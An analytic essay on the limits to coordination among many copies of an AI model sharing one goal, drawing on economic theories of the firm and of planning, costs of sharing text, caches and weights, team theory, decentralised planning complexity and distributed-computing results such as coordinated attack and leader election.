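Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI removes much of the need to leave decisions to the person on the spot. Their model applies the property-rights theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore to a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. All three put in effort, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Each party's share of the income depends on how much it adds to the various groups that could form, so a manager who owns her café, and could run it without headquarters, has more reason to make the effort.

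Headquarters, for its part, can make the cafés' decisions fit together. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on effort, and let α be the fraction of that return, before this gain, that a manager could achieve without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could achieve a fifth of the return alone, joint direction has to raise it by more than 60%. Now suppose that only the manager of each café knows how to run it. Headquarters can do nothing with a café without its manager, so owning all the cafés brings no extra gain, and it is always better for the managers to own them.

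Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI changes this through two channels. The first is that AI turns local knowledge into data that can travel. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive that a certain customer loves peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now find such things in its sales records. Once headquarters has the knowledge, the condition above applies again. The second channel is processing capacity. If headquarters can attend to only *K* of *N* local units, and the units are alike, the condition becomes

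λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α at a fifth, λ must be above 12 for a headquarters that can attend to ten cafés, above 2.4 for one that can attend to 50, and above 1.2 for one that can attend to all 100. The model therefore predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers as headquarters become able to attend to more cafés.

Several cases fit these predictions. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Between the 1970s and today, the share of American retail sales going to the four largest firms rose from under 15% to over 40%. But this trend began long before modern AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that it need not predict what more powerful AI will do. Jensen and Meckling also discuss Mrs. Fields, along with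 an opposite case, the department store chain J.C. Penney. It installed satellite television so that its central buyers could show goods to local managers, who then chose their own stock. Cheaper communication can therefore also bring central knowledge to the branches.

Copies with shared values do not bargain over income, so half of the model does not apply to them. That half includes the result that managers should own their cafés when their knowledge cannot be transferred. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this result as a formal version of Hayek's argument, but it depends on differences in motive, which Hayek's argument does not require. The part of the model that still matters for copies is the ratio of *K* to *N*, which is how much of the bloc its centre can attend to at once.

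### Planners that improve and economies that grow

That ratio need not rise as AI improves, because AI also adds to what there is to plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig briefly acknowledge this as a "red queen" scenario, in which machines that are good at handling unforeseen events also create more of them. The name comes from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. If a better headquarters can attend to ten times as many units, but the same technology has multiplied the units by ten, *K*/*N* is unchanged. The headquarters would cover a smaller share than before if the links between units also mattered, since 1,000 units form 499,500 pairs and 10,000 units form about 50 million.

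Some evidence points the other way. The essayist Gwern notes in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that people have solved ever larger planning problems as computers, algorithms and data have improved. An improving planner can therefore come closer to solving a problem of fixed size. It is less clear whether it can come closer to planning an economy full of agents as capable as itself, and nobody has yet been able to test this.

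A bloc could avoid the race by running internal prices. Each copy would have a budget for resources such as steel, electricity or computing time, and would bid for them according to how much they would help the common goal. Each new copy would make the economy more complicated, but it would also make decisions about its own part of that economy. Growing complexity would therefore limit how much the centre can direct in detail, but not how many copies can work for the same end. The bloc would still need quotas or direct messages for anything like Weitzman's ball bearings, where being roughly right is not good enough.

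### Can a bloc calculate without outside prices?

Mises's argument that planners need prices from trade between separate owners is also an objection to these internal prices. In *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization*, Klein (1996) stresses that the objection would hold even if everyone worked as hard as the planners wanted, because the planners would still have to choose among countless ways to combine land, machines and materials.

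Murray Rothbard, a follower of Mises, applied this to firms. Suppose one division of a firm makes an engine part and another uses it. If other companies also trade the part, the firm can use its market price to work out which division is making money. If the firm is the only maker and the only user, it has to invent a price, which Rothbard called "only an arbitrary symbol", and may then expand the wrong division. Klein concludes that a firm is limited by its need for outside markets in everything it trades internally. The difficulty grows as more of these markets disappear, and a firm that owned the whole economy would have none. Mises thought the Soviet Union could plan at all only because it could look up prices abroad.

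This limit depends on a firm's share of the economy, not on how many members it has. Klein notes that one other seller of the part is enough for Rothbard's purposes. A bloc of a billion copies could therefore still calculate if outsiders traded the same goods, while even a bloc of a thousand could not if it owned everything. The argument is an objection to a singleton that has absorbed all production, but hardly to a very large bloc that exists alongside others.

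This argument is weaker than it looks, even against a singleton. If a copy that runs a railway and a copy that runs a shipyard bid for the same steel, the resulting price would reflect what the steel would contribute in its next best use, as far as the two copies can judge. The socialist economist Oskar Lange proposed something similar in the 1930s, with a planning board that would adjust prices by trial and error until shortages and surpluses disappeared. Mises replied that the managers would not be staking anything of their own, and that nobody can "play" at speculation and investment. But loyal copies would take the bidding seriously because they care about the result.

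A different part of Mises's reply is harder to answer. He argued that the important work of a market is done by investors who disagree about the future and bet money on their views. Some bet on railways, others bet on ships, and those who are wrong lose the means to bet again. Copies with the same training may make the same forecast, and then their bids will match even if the forecast is wrong. The bloc could give some copies different information, or instruct them to look for opportunities that the rest have missed. Nobody knows how much of a real market's disagreement this would reproduce.

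*Economic Calculation and the Organization of Markets*, an article in the *Review of Austrian Economics*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides by arguing that there would be no calculation problem if organising exchange cost nothing. On this view, how well a bloc can use its members' knowledge depends on how many resources its internal bidding uses and how much information is lost in the process, which does not imply a fixed maximum size.

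### Who tells the bloc that it is wrong?

Prices inside a bloc can guide its members towards a goal, but they cannot show that the bloc is pursuing the goal badly. If every copy overestimates the demand for railways, they will bid too much for the steel to build them, and the internal accounts will show the railway division making a large profit. Gwern describes markets and evolution as backstops that provide ground truth for other kinds of optimisation. A firm can plan internally by any method, but it goes bankrupt if its plans are bad enough.

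In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel bases his argument for market correction on this point. He compares profits and losses to a "loss function", the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and says the outside check can be slower than internal planning as long as it is unbiased. He also suggests that a firm could hold an evolutionary contest among its departments, giving more computing power and labour to those that perform well. Copies would be good at this, since a losing department would not fight to survive. But the firm would still choose the measure of performance, and every department could do well on a bad measure.

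A bloc that trades with others can check its own work against theirs with little extra effort. Jensen and Meckling recommend letting a firm's divisions buy from anyone, so that a division that makes poor parts loses customers even within the firm. Copies could follow the same rule and buy from outsiders whenever the outsiders were better. This would catch errors missing from internal reports, including errors that all the copies share, as long as the outsiders do not make them too.

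Measured results also provide an outside check, and for some goals they are a better one than markets. A bridge can fall even if its builders believed it was sound, and a bloc running a vaccine programme to reduce infections could count them without selling anything. Such measures work less well for comparing unlike things, such as a bridge in one region and a vaccine programme in another, and some results take decades to arrive. A singleton would have to rely on them entirely, because it would have no competitors and no customers who could go elsewhere.

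## What does it cost to share what each copy has learned?

If copies could pool everything they learned with almost no effort, most of the problem of scattered knowledge would disappear. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that AGIs will come close to this. People need prices, contracts and specialised colleagues, it argues, because they cannot share the contents of their minds directly, whereas AGIs will be able to "fork and merge". It expects an AGI that masters protein folding or contract law to send the relevant weights to the others "like copying a file", giving them years of experience in milliseconds. Copies would then have no more reason to trade with one another than the two halves of a brain do.

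Copies can share what they know by writing it down, by sending each other the internal states a model builds up as it reads, or by combining changes to their weights. Agents in every deployed system exchange information only as text, according to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), a study of the alternatives.

### Messages and shared files

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each copy writes *w* tokens an hour and can read *R*, it can read everything that *R*/*w* others write. If copies write 10,000 tokens an hour and can read a million, each can keep up with 100 others. When each of the *N* copies in a group reads everything the others write, the group reads *wN*(*N* − 1) tokens an hour, which grows roughly as *N*². With 10,000 copies, that is about a trillion tokens an hour, and each copy would have to read 100 times as much as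 it can.

A group that insists on full mutual awareness also gains very little from new members. Suppose reading and writing compete for the same time, so that a copy could write *w* tokens in an hour or read *R*, but not both. If everyone reads everything the others write, the share of time each copy has left for its own work is

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*N* − 1)*w*/*R*).

With the same figures, 101 copies each spend half their time on their own work and together produce about as much as 50 copies working full time. A group of 1,001 produces as much as 91 working full time. The total never reaches 100, which is *R*/*w*, however many copies join. Faster hardware does not raise this limit if it speeds up reading and writing equally.

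Records of real coding agents give a rough ratio of reading to writing. *TraceLab* (2026) collected the sessions of 43 developers, and *TokTier* (2026) reports totals for 4,265 of these sessions. The agents read 2.34 billion new tokens and wrote 186.9 million, or about 12.5 to 1. An agent that used all of that reading to follow other agents' full output could keep up with only 12 of them, and would have no reading left for the code. The limit could be higher, because these agents read what their tasks called for, and a model can read much faster than it writes.

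A message also adds to costs after it is first read, because a model processes its whole context at every step. In the median step of the Claude Code sessions, 126,180 tokens were old context and 857 were new. Rereading stored context accounted for 59.5% of the money spent on all the sessions. Each report a copy reads therefore makes its later steps more expensive until the copy removes the report from its context.

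Shared files avoid much of this reading when a copy knows what to look for, since it can search them and open only what it needs. Jensen and Meckling's sentence about a customer's habits, which would have saved a deal, could go unread in a shared file for months because no copy had a reason to search for it.

Summaries reduce the load far more. Suppose 10,000 copies each send an hourly report of 10,000 tokens to one of 100 summarisers. Each summariser reads 100 reports, the most it can manage, and condenses them into one summary of 10,000 tokens. One more copy reads the 100 summaries and writes a final one for everybody to read. The group reads about 201 million tokens an hour instead of a trillion, and needs only 101 extra copies to do the summarising.

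But the final summary has 10,000 tokens to cover 10,000 copies, so each copy's hour of work gets one token on average. With a million copies and another layer of summarisers, each hour would get a hundredth of a token. As the group grows, the cost per copy hardly changes, but the share of each copy's knowledge that reaches everyone falls in inverse proportion to the group's size.

How much this matters depends on what the summaries leave out. If 50 copies report the same fault, one line can cover all of them, but facts that matter only in combination are much harder to keep. One copy might notice that a supplier has changed its glue, while another, under a different summariser, notices that this glue fails in the cold. Neither fact looks important alone. If summarisers kept one detail in a hundred at random, both facts would reach the top copy only one time in 10,000. Good summarisers would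 do much better than chance, but they would still have to judge each fact without seeing the other. The originals remain on file, but someone has to suspect a connection before looking for it.

### Sending internal states

As a model reads, it computes a large set of numbers for each token and stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, which it uses to write later text. A copy that receives another copy's KV cache can continue as if it had read the same text. Researchers call this latent communication because the sender does not have to put the information into words.

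The argument for sharing internal states instead of text is that words leave a lot out. Liu (2026) calculates in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of eighteen methods, that choosing one token conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits, while the internal state behind the choice has room for more than 40,000. That state can include the alternatives the model considered and how sure it was. But the larger figure is a capacity, and nobody knows how much of it would be useful to another copy. A sender can also write a longer message and say that it is unsure.

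Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* with copies of one model that worked as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each copy passed on its KV cache, and only the last one wrote text. These teams were up to 14.6% more accurate than single models and teams that used text. They also produced 71–84% fewer tokens and finished about four times as fast. The average gain in accuracy over teams that used text was only 2.8% when the copies worked in sequence.

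This gain may not have come from the content of the caches. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) reran the system and sometimes gave the last copy a cache from a different question. On school mathematics and science questions, three sizes of the Qwen3 model scored within 2.8 percentage points of their results with the right cache. On medical exam questions, a blank cache lowered the middle-sized model's score by 14.7 points, but the wrong cache lowered it by only 0.4. The sender's reasoning about the particular question therefore contributed almost nothing.

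The last copy could have answered these questions alone, so Cheng and colleagues also built a test in which it needed facts that only the sender had. The sender saw four pairs of invented words, and the receiver had to match one of them. The same middle-sized Qwen3 model answered all 1,500 questions correctly with the right cache, and about 24% with a cache that lacked the facts. It also answered all of them correctly when its prompt gave the facts as ordinary text. Cheng and colleagues included the text condition to check that the task was possible, not to compare the two channels. Still, text was enough for facts this short. Another model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, answered 84–86% of questions correctly with the cache and more than 99% with text.

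Latent communication looks better when the sender has more to convey. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) trained a translator between the caches of different models, and when the receiver lacked the sender's context, this beat text in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and Qwen3 models. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) trained a smaller translator to send only what the receiver lacked. In early experiments with agents that had different contexts, it raised the share of exactly correct answers by 23% and was 8.5 times faster than text. These gains are far smaller than the thousandfold improvement that a count of bits might suggest.

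Caches are also large. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) puts the cache of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B at 320 kibibytes per token, roughly 80,000 times the size of the text. A context of 64,000 tokens takes up about 21 gigabytes, which would cross a fast link inside a data centre in half a second. Newer model designs need much smaller caches. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by the Chinese lab Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured how quickly models generate cache data from a request of 32,000 tokens. A conventional model produced 60 gigabits a second, and one that uses full attention in only some of its layers produced under 5.

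The size of the receiver's context window is a limit that is harder to overcome, because a copy's full cache takes up as much of the window as the original text would. Yoon and Yu describe coding sessions with a median context of 66,700 tokens, counting only steps that fitted Llama's window of 128,000 tokens. Two contexts of that median length would not fit in one window. A translator like the one Rossi and colleagues built can compress the cache first, but it leaves some information out, as a written summary does.

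Handing over a cache directly in place of text also requires both copies to have the same weights, according to *Agent Primitives* (2026), which builds agent teams on this method. Copies whose weights have changed separately would need a trained translator, as different models do.

### Combining changes to the weights

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, each of which reduces its errors on the current data. When two copies train on different data, their weights change in different directions, and averaging them afterwards does not give the weights one model would have learned from all the data.

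A model with a single weight, *x*, shows why. Suppose copy A's data give an error of *x*², which is lowest at 0, and copy B's data give an error of 4(*x* − 10)², which is lowest at 10. The total error is lowest at *x* = 8, where it is 80. If each copy trains alone to its own best value, the average of the two is 5, where the total error is 125. Averaging the two values doesn't account for B's error growing faster than A's as the weight moves away from each copy's best value. If the copies instead combined their changes after every small step, they would reach 8.

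This problem first became important in federated learning, in which phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) calls it client drift and shows that it occurs even if every participant takes part in every round and uses all of its data. The paper proves that, in some cases, the standard averaging method's error after *r* rounds is at least proportional to (*G*/*r*)², where *G* measures how much the participants' data pull the model in different directions. In those cases, doubling *G* doubles the number of rounds this bound requires for the same accuracy.

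In their remedy, each participant estimates how its direction differs from the group's and corrects every step accordingly. They prove that this works no matter how much the participants' data differ. The participants must send their corrections along with their changes, which doubles the size of each message.

Training a large model in several places at once raises the same difficulty. In the usual method, all the machines combine their changes after every step, which requires very fast links. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each group of machines, or worker, train its own copy for many steps before the workers combine their changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, describes a version in which the workers don't wait for one another. In the paper, eight workers trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion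 tokens, synchronising each part of the model every 24 steps. The model averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for the usual method, which used about a hundred times the bandwidth.

At large scale, keeping the copies exactly alike also means that a failure in one place can stop all of them. In Google's simulations, each chip fails about once a year, so a system of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every half minute. A system that trained in lockstep did useful work only 58% of the time, even though it could drop broken parts and continue, compared with 88% for eight workers that trained separately.

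Accuracy falls further with more workers. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 178 million parameters on a fixed amount of data, split among up to 128 workers that synchronised every 30 steps. They also tested IsoLoCo, their own version of the usual method, which keeps a few strong directions from dominating the combined change. The table compares the two methods' final error in predicting text.

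| Workers | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about equal | 1.0% lower |
| 8 | 2.4% higher | 0.3% higher |
| 32 | 6.8% higher | 3.9% higher |
| 128 | 16.5% higher | 9.7% higher |

Synchronising less often also did damage, but less. With eight workers, synchronising every 240 steps instead of every 30 raised DiLoCo's error by 2% and IsoLoCo's by 3.5%. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), which used two workers, a measure of how badly the model predicts text rose from 34.1 when the workers synchronised at every step to 36.4 when they did so every 512 steps. Skipping a planned synchronisation is riskier because, as *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) points out, DiLoCo relies on it to remove the differences that have built up between workers.

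The figures for 128 workers probably overstate the problem for a large bloc. Because Horoi and colleagues kept the total batch of data fixed, each of the 128 workers saw only two passages of text per step. The problem was also smaller for larger models. At 64 workers, DiLoCo's error was 10.9% higher than the usual method's for the small model and 8.7% higher for one about three times as large.

In another respect, these experiments are too easy, because all the workers were learning the same task from random portions of the same data. Copies working in a hospital and a tax office would learn different things. Model merging, which combines models after each has trained on its own task, is closer to this case. Horoi and colleagues review that research and report that the merged model is often worse at each task than the model trained specifically for it. The models interfere with each other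 more when there are more of them and when they have trained apart for longer. A bloc that wants to merge its copies with little loss of performance would therefore have to do it often, before they have learned much that is different.

### Does fork-and-merge survive continual learning?

A bloc can avoid averaging by collecting its copies' records in one place, training a single model on them and giving every copy the new weights. In the earlier example, 10,000 copies write 100 million tokens an hour, so their records would take about 14 months to reach the trillion tokens on which Google trained its model. The central model has to learn from each token only once, whereas full mutual awareness would require 10,000 copies to read it. The work therefore grows in proportion to *N* instead of *N*², which makes this the strongest version of the fork-and-merge argument.

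Commenters on *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* doubted that merging would stay easy once AI systems have continual learning, the ability to keep learning as they work. If each copy changes its own weights, the copies may no longer be compatible. A bloc could still clone a copy that had learned something valuable, but if the clone replaced another copy, it would lack what the replaced copy had learned. The copies would stay compatible if they kept new knowledge in their contexts instead, but contexts fill up, and a skill recorded in one copy's notes may depend on other things in those notes. Another commenter compared borrowed weights to a borrowed software library, which is easy to copy but takes a lot of work to integrate.

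The essay's author replied that continual learning would presumably stop new training from erasing old skills, and that copies need to share only summaries. People become competent at most jobs within six months to three years, and much of what they learn in that time is general skill that an AI would already have. The author therefore expects job-specific knowledge to be small enough that a single model could hold it for nearly all jobs. The most persistent commenter on this point thought that the number of important new contexts would keep growing at least as fast as a model's capacity to learn them.

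Nobody has settled this disagreement, but central training handles lasting knowledge much better than short-lived facts. If one copy discovers a better way to stitch a wound, the discovery will still be useful when the next set of weights arrives, and every copy can then have it without extra work. If a copy learns that a ward has two free beds, the beds will probably be full by then. Most of Hayek's examples are short-lived facts like this, and a copy that needs them sooner has to get them through messages or caches, where the limits on reading still apply.

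As in Hayek's tin example, internal prices could also pass on the effects of such facts before the copies receive new weights. This weakens the claim that copies would have no use for trade.

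## What goes wrong when agents share a goal but not their information?

Copies that cannot share everything in time have to act on partial information, and each has a different part. Economists study this situation with the theory of teams, which Marschak (1955) presented in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* as a first step towards a scientific study of organisations. A team is a group whose members have the same interests and beliefs but make different decisions and may have different information. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considered the theory well suited to large organisations, including planned economies run by officials of the kind Oskar Lange imagined. Human officials have the same interests only approximately, but we have assumed that copies have exactly the same interests.

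A team chooses its rules before anyone observes anything, when it knows only which situations could arise and how likely each one is. As Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, explains, each member later learns some of the facts and acts on them by its own rule. If member *i* observes *y*ᵢ and has the rule *a*ᵢ, the team wants the set of rules that maximises the average value of

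*u*(*a*₁(*y*₁), …, *a*ₙ(*y*ₙ), θ),

where θ is the true situation and *u* is the payoff that all members share. A single decision-maker with all the observations could let every action depend on all of them. In a team, *a*₁ can depend only on *y*₁.

### How much is a message worth?

Arrow works through a case in which each manager controls one resource. In a version with two copies and invented figures, one copy runs a warehouse of batteries and the other a warehouse of motors. Each morning, each warehouse has 10, 20 or 30 parts, with equal probability, and each copy sees only its own stock. A battery and a motor together make an electric bicycle worth $100. Either part sells for $40 alone, but a part that reaches the bicycle factory without the other is worth nothing.

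If both copies knew both stocks, each would send as many parts as the smaller stock contained. Arrow proves that without that knowledge, the best rule is for each copy to send what it has up to the same ceiling and sell the rest. In this example the best ceiling is 10. Raising it to 11 would bring in an extra $44 on average, because both copies have an eleventh part on four mornings in nine. But each copy has one on two mornings in three, so together they would give up an average of $53 in separate sales.

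| What the copies do | Average daily income |
|---|---|
| Sell every part separately | $1,600 |
| Send no messages and follow the best joint rule | $1,800 |
| The battery copy reports its stock to the motor copy | $1,800 |
| Each copy says whether it has more than 10 parts | $1,889 |
| Each copy reports its exact stock | $1,911 |

A report in one direction adds nothing here. The motor copy can now avoid sending motors that have no battery, but the battery copy still doesn't know how many motors there are. Each extra battery it sends costs $40 in lost sales and has a two in three chance of being matched with a motor, which would gain $60, so the team only breaks even on average. If each copy sends the other a yes or no, the team gets 80% of what full sharing would add. If exact reports cost $30 a day more than these short answers, the team should use the short answers, even though the copies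 will sometimes make decisions they would change if they knew everything.

A larger team does not always gain more from communicating. Suppose the product needs ten kinds of part instead of two, and each part sells for $8 alone, so a full set still brings $80 as separate parts and $100 as a product. Full sharing would add only about $3.50 a day. On 98% of mornings at least one of the ten warehouses has only 10 parts, so a ceiling of 10 is nearly always right even without sharing.

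Agents that share a goal may still fail to find the best rule. Suppose both copies have a ceiling of 20, which brings in $1,711 a day. If the battery copy alone lowered its ceiling to 10, income would fall to $1,533, because many motors would arrive without batteries. Neither copy can raise income by changing its own rule, so they have to choose their rules jointly to do better. The same is true if both send nothing, which brings in $1,600. The copies can therefore be stuck in a poor equilibrium while wanting exactly the same thing, although Wei Dai listed poor equilibria among the costs that shared values would remove.

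In some team problems, a set of rules that no member can improve alone is also the best for the team. *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955; journal version 1962) studies one such class: one-off decisions in which losses grow smoothly and ever faster with the size of the team's mistakes. As *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts, Radner showed that if all the unknown quantities follow bell curves and the loss grows with the square of the error, each member can do no better than multiply its observations by fixed numbers and add them up. The general problem, however, is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

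### Why is it so hard to plan for two agents?

The warehouse copies make one decision a day and start afresh the next morning. In longer tasks, each action changes what the agents will see and can do later. For example, when two robots are pushing a box across a room, they could spend any time they use for communicating on pushing instead. Researchers call this kind of problem a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and acts, the combined actions change the state of the world, and all the agents receive the same reward. A plan must specify what each agent will do after every sequence of observations it might receive.

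Such plans quickly become enormous. If an agent has two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, a five-step plan has to cover 31 situations, and there are about two billion possible plans. For two agents, there are nearly five billion billion pairs of plans. A single agent does not need to search all its plans, because it can work backwards from the last step and find the best action for each situation separately. This does not work with two agents, because each agent's best action depends on what the other will do, and the other could be in any of several situations that the first cannot tell apart.

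Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013; the paper dates from around 2000) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that planning is much harder when agents share a goal but not their information. Their results here are for tasks with fewer steps than the world has states. If one agent sees the whole state, the time needed to find the best plan grows only as a power of the problem's size. If one agent sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. With two or more agents, it is NEXP-complete. No method can then solve every such problem in a time that grows only as a power of its size, however fast the computers or intelligent the copies. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, which means roughly that each small addition to the problem squares the time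 needed.

The proof uses a game with tiles. Two agents are each told the position of one randomly chosen square on an imaginary grid. Without communicating, each names a type of tile for its square. If the squares are neighbours, the tiles must fit together, and if they are the same square, the tiles must match. Because neither agent knows the other's square, they can be certain of winning only if they agree in advance on a tiling of the whole grid. On a grid with about a million squares on each side, telling the agents their positions takes only 80 steps, but the tiling has about a trillion squares.

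This game would be easy if the agents told each other their positions once before choosing. They could then use a short list to find two tiles that fit and ignore the rest of the grid. In general, agents that communicate freely and instantly are equivalent to a single agent that has all their observations. Bernstein and colleagues also considered teams of three or more whose combined observations always reveal the whole state. Planning for these teams is NEXP-complete when they cannot communicate, but it would become the easiest kind of problem in the paper if they shared all their observations immediately.

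This jump in difficulty comes between one agent and two, which matters for the maximum size of a bloc. A team of a hundred has far more plans to consider than a team of two, but Bernstein and colleagues place both in the same complexity class. The theorem therefore implies that even two agents with imperfect communication can't always compute their best plan.

The theorem is also about perfect plans, and in the tile game an imperfect plan can still win almost every time. Two random squares on a grid of that size are almost never neighbours. Agents that named tiles with no plan at all would lose fewer than four times in a trillion games, and the only difficulty is in avoiding those few losses.

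In other problems, the quality of an approximation depends more on the method. One method improves one agent's rule at a time while holding the others fixed, so each step is an ordinary single-agent problem. If the warehouse copies started by sending everything and then improved their rules this way, they would stop at a ceiling of 20, which earns 95% of the best income possible without messages. Trying other starting points, including a ceiling of 10, would recover the remaining 5%. Worst-case theorems do not show which of these examples real tasks resemble more.

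### Can copies ever be certain that they agree?

Some joint actions are worth taking only if everyone takes part. In a problem the computer scientist Jim Gray posed in 1978, two divisions of an army camp on hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn, but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends back an acknowledgement. But B will not attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on.

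*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that no number of acknowledgements is enough. Suppose some plan works after a certain number of messages have arrived, and no plan works with fewer. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must always attack together, the other general has to attack even if the message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, so a plan with fewer messages would work, which contradicts the assumption.

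The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds only one level. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages can always get lost, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so anyway. Guaranteed delivery is not enough either if the delivery time is uncertain. If a message arrives either at once or after one second, each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another second, so reaching every level would take forever. A shared clock would solve this timing problem, because one second after the message was sent, both sides could be sure that it had arrived.

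These levels of knowledge can affect what a group can do. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice then reasons that Bob would have said yes if he had seen a clean face, so she must be muddy, and Bob reasons the same way about her. Before the announcement, both knew that at least one of them was muddy, but neither knew that the other knew it. Telling each child in private would not have helped. A head office that sends the same instruction to separate copies of an agent should therefore also tell each copy who else is receiving it.

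In practice, generals and computers can accept a small risk. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, independently of the others. If General A sends the order five times and attacks, and B attacks if at least one message arrives, the chance that A attacks alone is one in ten billion. A larger group needs few extra messages per member. If a head office sends the same order five times to each of a million copies, the chance that any of them misses it is about one in 10,000, and a sixth message reduces this to one in a million.

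Real failures are often not independent, because one cut cable can stop all five messages. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2020) describes a method by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch that works even if an opponent decides which messages get through. Two copies exchange messages for *R* rounds. One of them picks a random number from 1 to *R* and includes it in its messages, which the opponent can't read. Each copy also keeps a level, which starts at zero and then is always one higher than the highest level it knows the other has reached. At the end, a copy acts only if it knows that both are in favour, it knows the random number, and its level is at least that number. The two levels never differ by more than one, so the copies can disagree only if the random number equals the higher level. The chance of that is at most 1 in *R*.

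Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) proved in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* that no method can do better against such an opponent if a single vote against acting has to stop everyone. A hundred rounds leave a 1% risk, and reducing it to one in a million takes a million rounds, or nearly three hours if each round lasts a hundredth of a second. This limit is a serious problem for an irreversible action coordinated over a line that an enemy might cut, but it hardly matters for most joint work, because a copy that finds itself acting alone can stop and try again. Halpern and Moses give the example of databases, whose separate sites record the same transaction at slightly different times, so their records differ only for a moment.

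Copies could also start with common knowledge that the generals lack, drawn from their shared weights or standing instructions. Halpern and Moses note that members of a community can have common knowledge without exchanging messages, as licensed drivers do of what a red light means. Designers can give processors such knowledge before they enter a system. The generals' problem assumes that neither will attack unless a message arrives, but copies with a shared clock and an instruction to attack at dawn on 1 March would need no messages. They would face the generals' problem again if one of them learned in February that the attack should be called off.

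### When copies are too alike

Sharing a plan can also be a problem when the members need to do different things. Suppose several copies are in identical positions, follow the same deterministic rule, and need one of them to take charge. Whatever makes one copy volunteer will make all of them volunteer. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that no such group can be sure of choosing a leader. Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* retells her argument with four processors in a ring, where opposite processors are always in the same state. When one decides it is the leader, so does the one opposite. Messages do not help, because processors in the same state send and receive the same messages and move to the same next state.

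Random numbers let identical processors choose a leader in a few rounds. In Itai and Rodeh's simplest method, each of the *a* remaining processors becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*, and every candidate sends a signal round the ring so that all the processors can count the candidates. If there is exactly one, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they take part in the next round, and if there are none, the same processors try again. In a large ring this takes 2.44 rounds on average, and the average stays below three for any number of processors. Each round lasts as long as a signal takes to go round the ring, so the method is still slow in a large ring, but other networks have shorter routes.

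The copies must also draw different random numbers. Two copies that start their random number generators from the same seed will draw the same numbers and remain identical. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) considers the more general case in which the random numbers are correlated. The copies also need some information about how many of them there are. Itai and Rodeh show that if processors know nothing about the size of their ring, no method that always finishes can keep the chance of a wrong count below a fixed limit. The two halves of a ring might by chance draw the same numbers for a while, and the processors in each half could then mistake it for the whole ring.

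Labels are better still when the copies have to divide up work. If seventeen copies each choose one of seventeen tasks at random, about six tasks will have no copy working on them. If the copies are numbered 1 to 17, each can take the task with its own number. Whoever starts the copies can number them, or the copies can draw their own labels at random. If a billion copies each draw a 128-bit number, the chance that any two will match is less than one in 10^20. Since labels are easy to assign even at this scale, being identical does not limit how many copies can work together.

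### How well can one copy predict another?

The similarity that makes copies collide also helps them predict one another. In Arrow's model, every manager knows the rules the others follow. Human managers have to agree on these rules and then learn from experience whether their colleagues keep to them. A copy can consider what it would do in another's place, or even start a new copy with the context the other probably has and see what it does. These predictions won't be perfect, because models usually generate text with some randomness, and small differences in context can change their decisions.

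In the bicycle example, good prediction could replace negotiation over rules. Two copies that each thought the problem through would both see that a ceiling of 10 is best, and each could rely on the other to see it too. They would then earn $1,800 a day instead of the $1,711 or $1,600 of the two traps. Better prediction could not raise their earnings further, because the $1,800 already assumes that each copy knows exactly what the other would do with any stock. Earning the remaining $111 a day would require knowing what the stock actually is.

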